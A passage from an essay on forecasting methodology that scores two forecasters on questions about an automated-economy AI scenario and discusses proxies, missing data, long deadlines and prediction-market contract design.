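| 5 | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 6 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Average | | | 0.068 | | 0.256 |

Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The believer wins easily, and the sceptic scores slightly worse than 0.25. But the sceptic is closer on the second and fourth questions, which are about the story's most worrying features: companies without people in charge and an economy that no longer needs human customers. A world of highly automated companies that people still owned and controlled could have produced the same six answers.

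The scores don't show how far a reader should change their mind. If the questions are independent, the believer gave the actual outcomes about 11 times the probability that the sceptic did. A reader who started with a 5% chance that the believer was right and a 95% chance that the sceptic was would then move to 37% for the believer. But the first and third questions both depend on software that can run a business unaided, so a yes to one makes a yes to the other more likely. If the reader ignores the third question to avoid the double counting that Scoblic warned about, the figure is 17%.

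### Poor proxies, missing data and distant deadlines

A statistic can stop representing what the forecaster cares about. If German law keeps requiring a human director, automated companies may each hire one who signs whatever the software proposes. The second question would then resolve "no" every year while human control disappeared. Publicity can make this worse, because people may try to influence a number that others watch. Page and colleagues acknowledged that forecasters might also distort their answers to promote a policy. It helps to pair a legal question with one about behaviour, such as how often directors reject the software's proposals.

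Official data often don't exist. If Eurostat never adds the first question to its survey, the forecasting question should be void, because a missing figure is not evidence that few businesses use such software. Voiding it would also improve the sceptic's average from 0.256 to 0.179, which is better than answering 50% every time.

Questions with distant deadlines are harder. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters of extreme risks get slow feedback on their accuracy and struggle to find good proxies for long-run outcomes. Asking the same question again is a partial solution. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel revisited a 2025 question about AI's effect on society by 2040. Repetition shows whose views are changing and in which direction, but not who is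 right. Someone must also still be there to record the answer when the deadline arrives. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series based on the extinction study, runs until 2100, while Foretell and its successors lasted only a few years.

Forecasters can ask whether a steady state still holds on a given date or lasts throughout a period, even though it is not a single event. "Will at least four developers stay within five points of the lead at the end of every year from 2027 to 2030?" can resolve no in any of those years but yes only at the end of 2030. Polymarket, another betting site, has used a cruder version. It listed ten events, including an American strike on Iran and a gold price of $8,000, and offered a contract that would resolve to "Nothing" if none of them occurred by the end of February 2026. The weakness of this approach is that whoever writes the list decides which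 events count. A list of strikes, shutdowns and price records would leave out a gradual loss of human influence, and the contract would resolve to "Nothing" even while that loss was under way.
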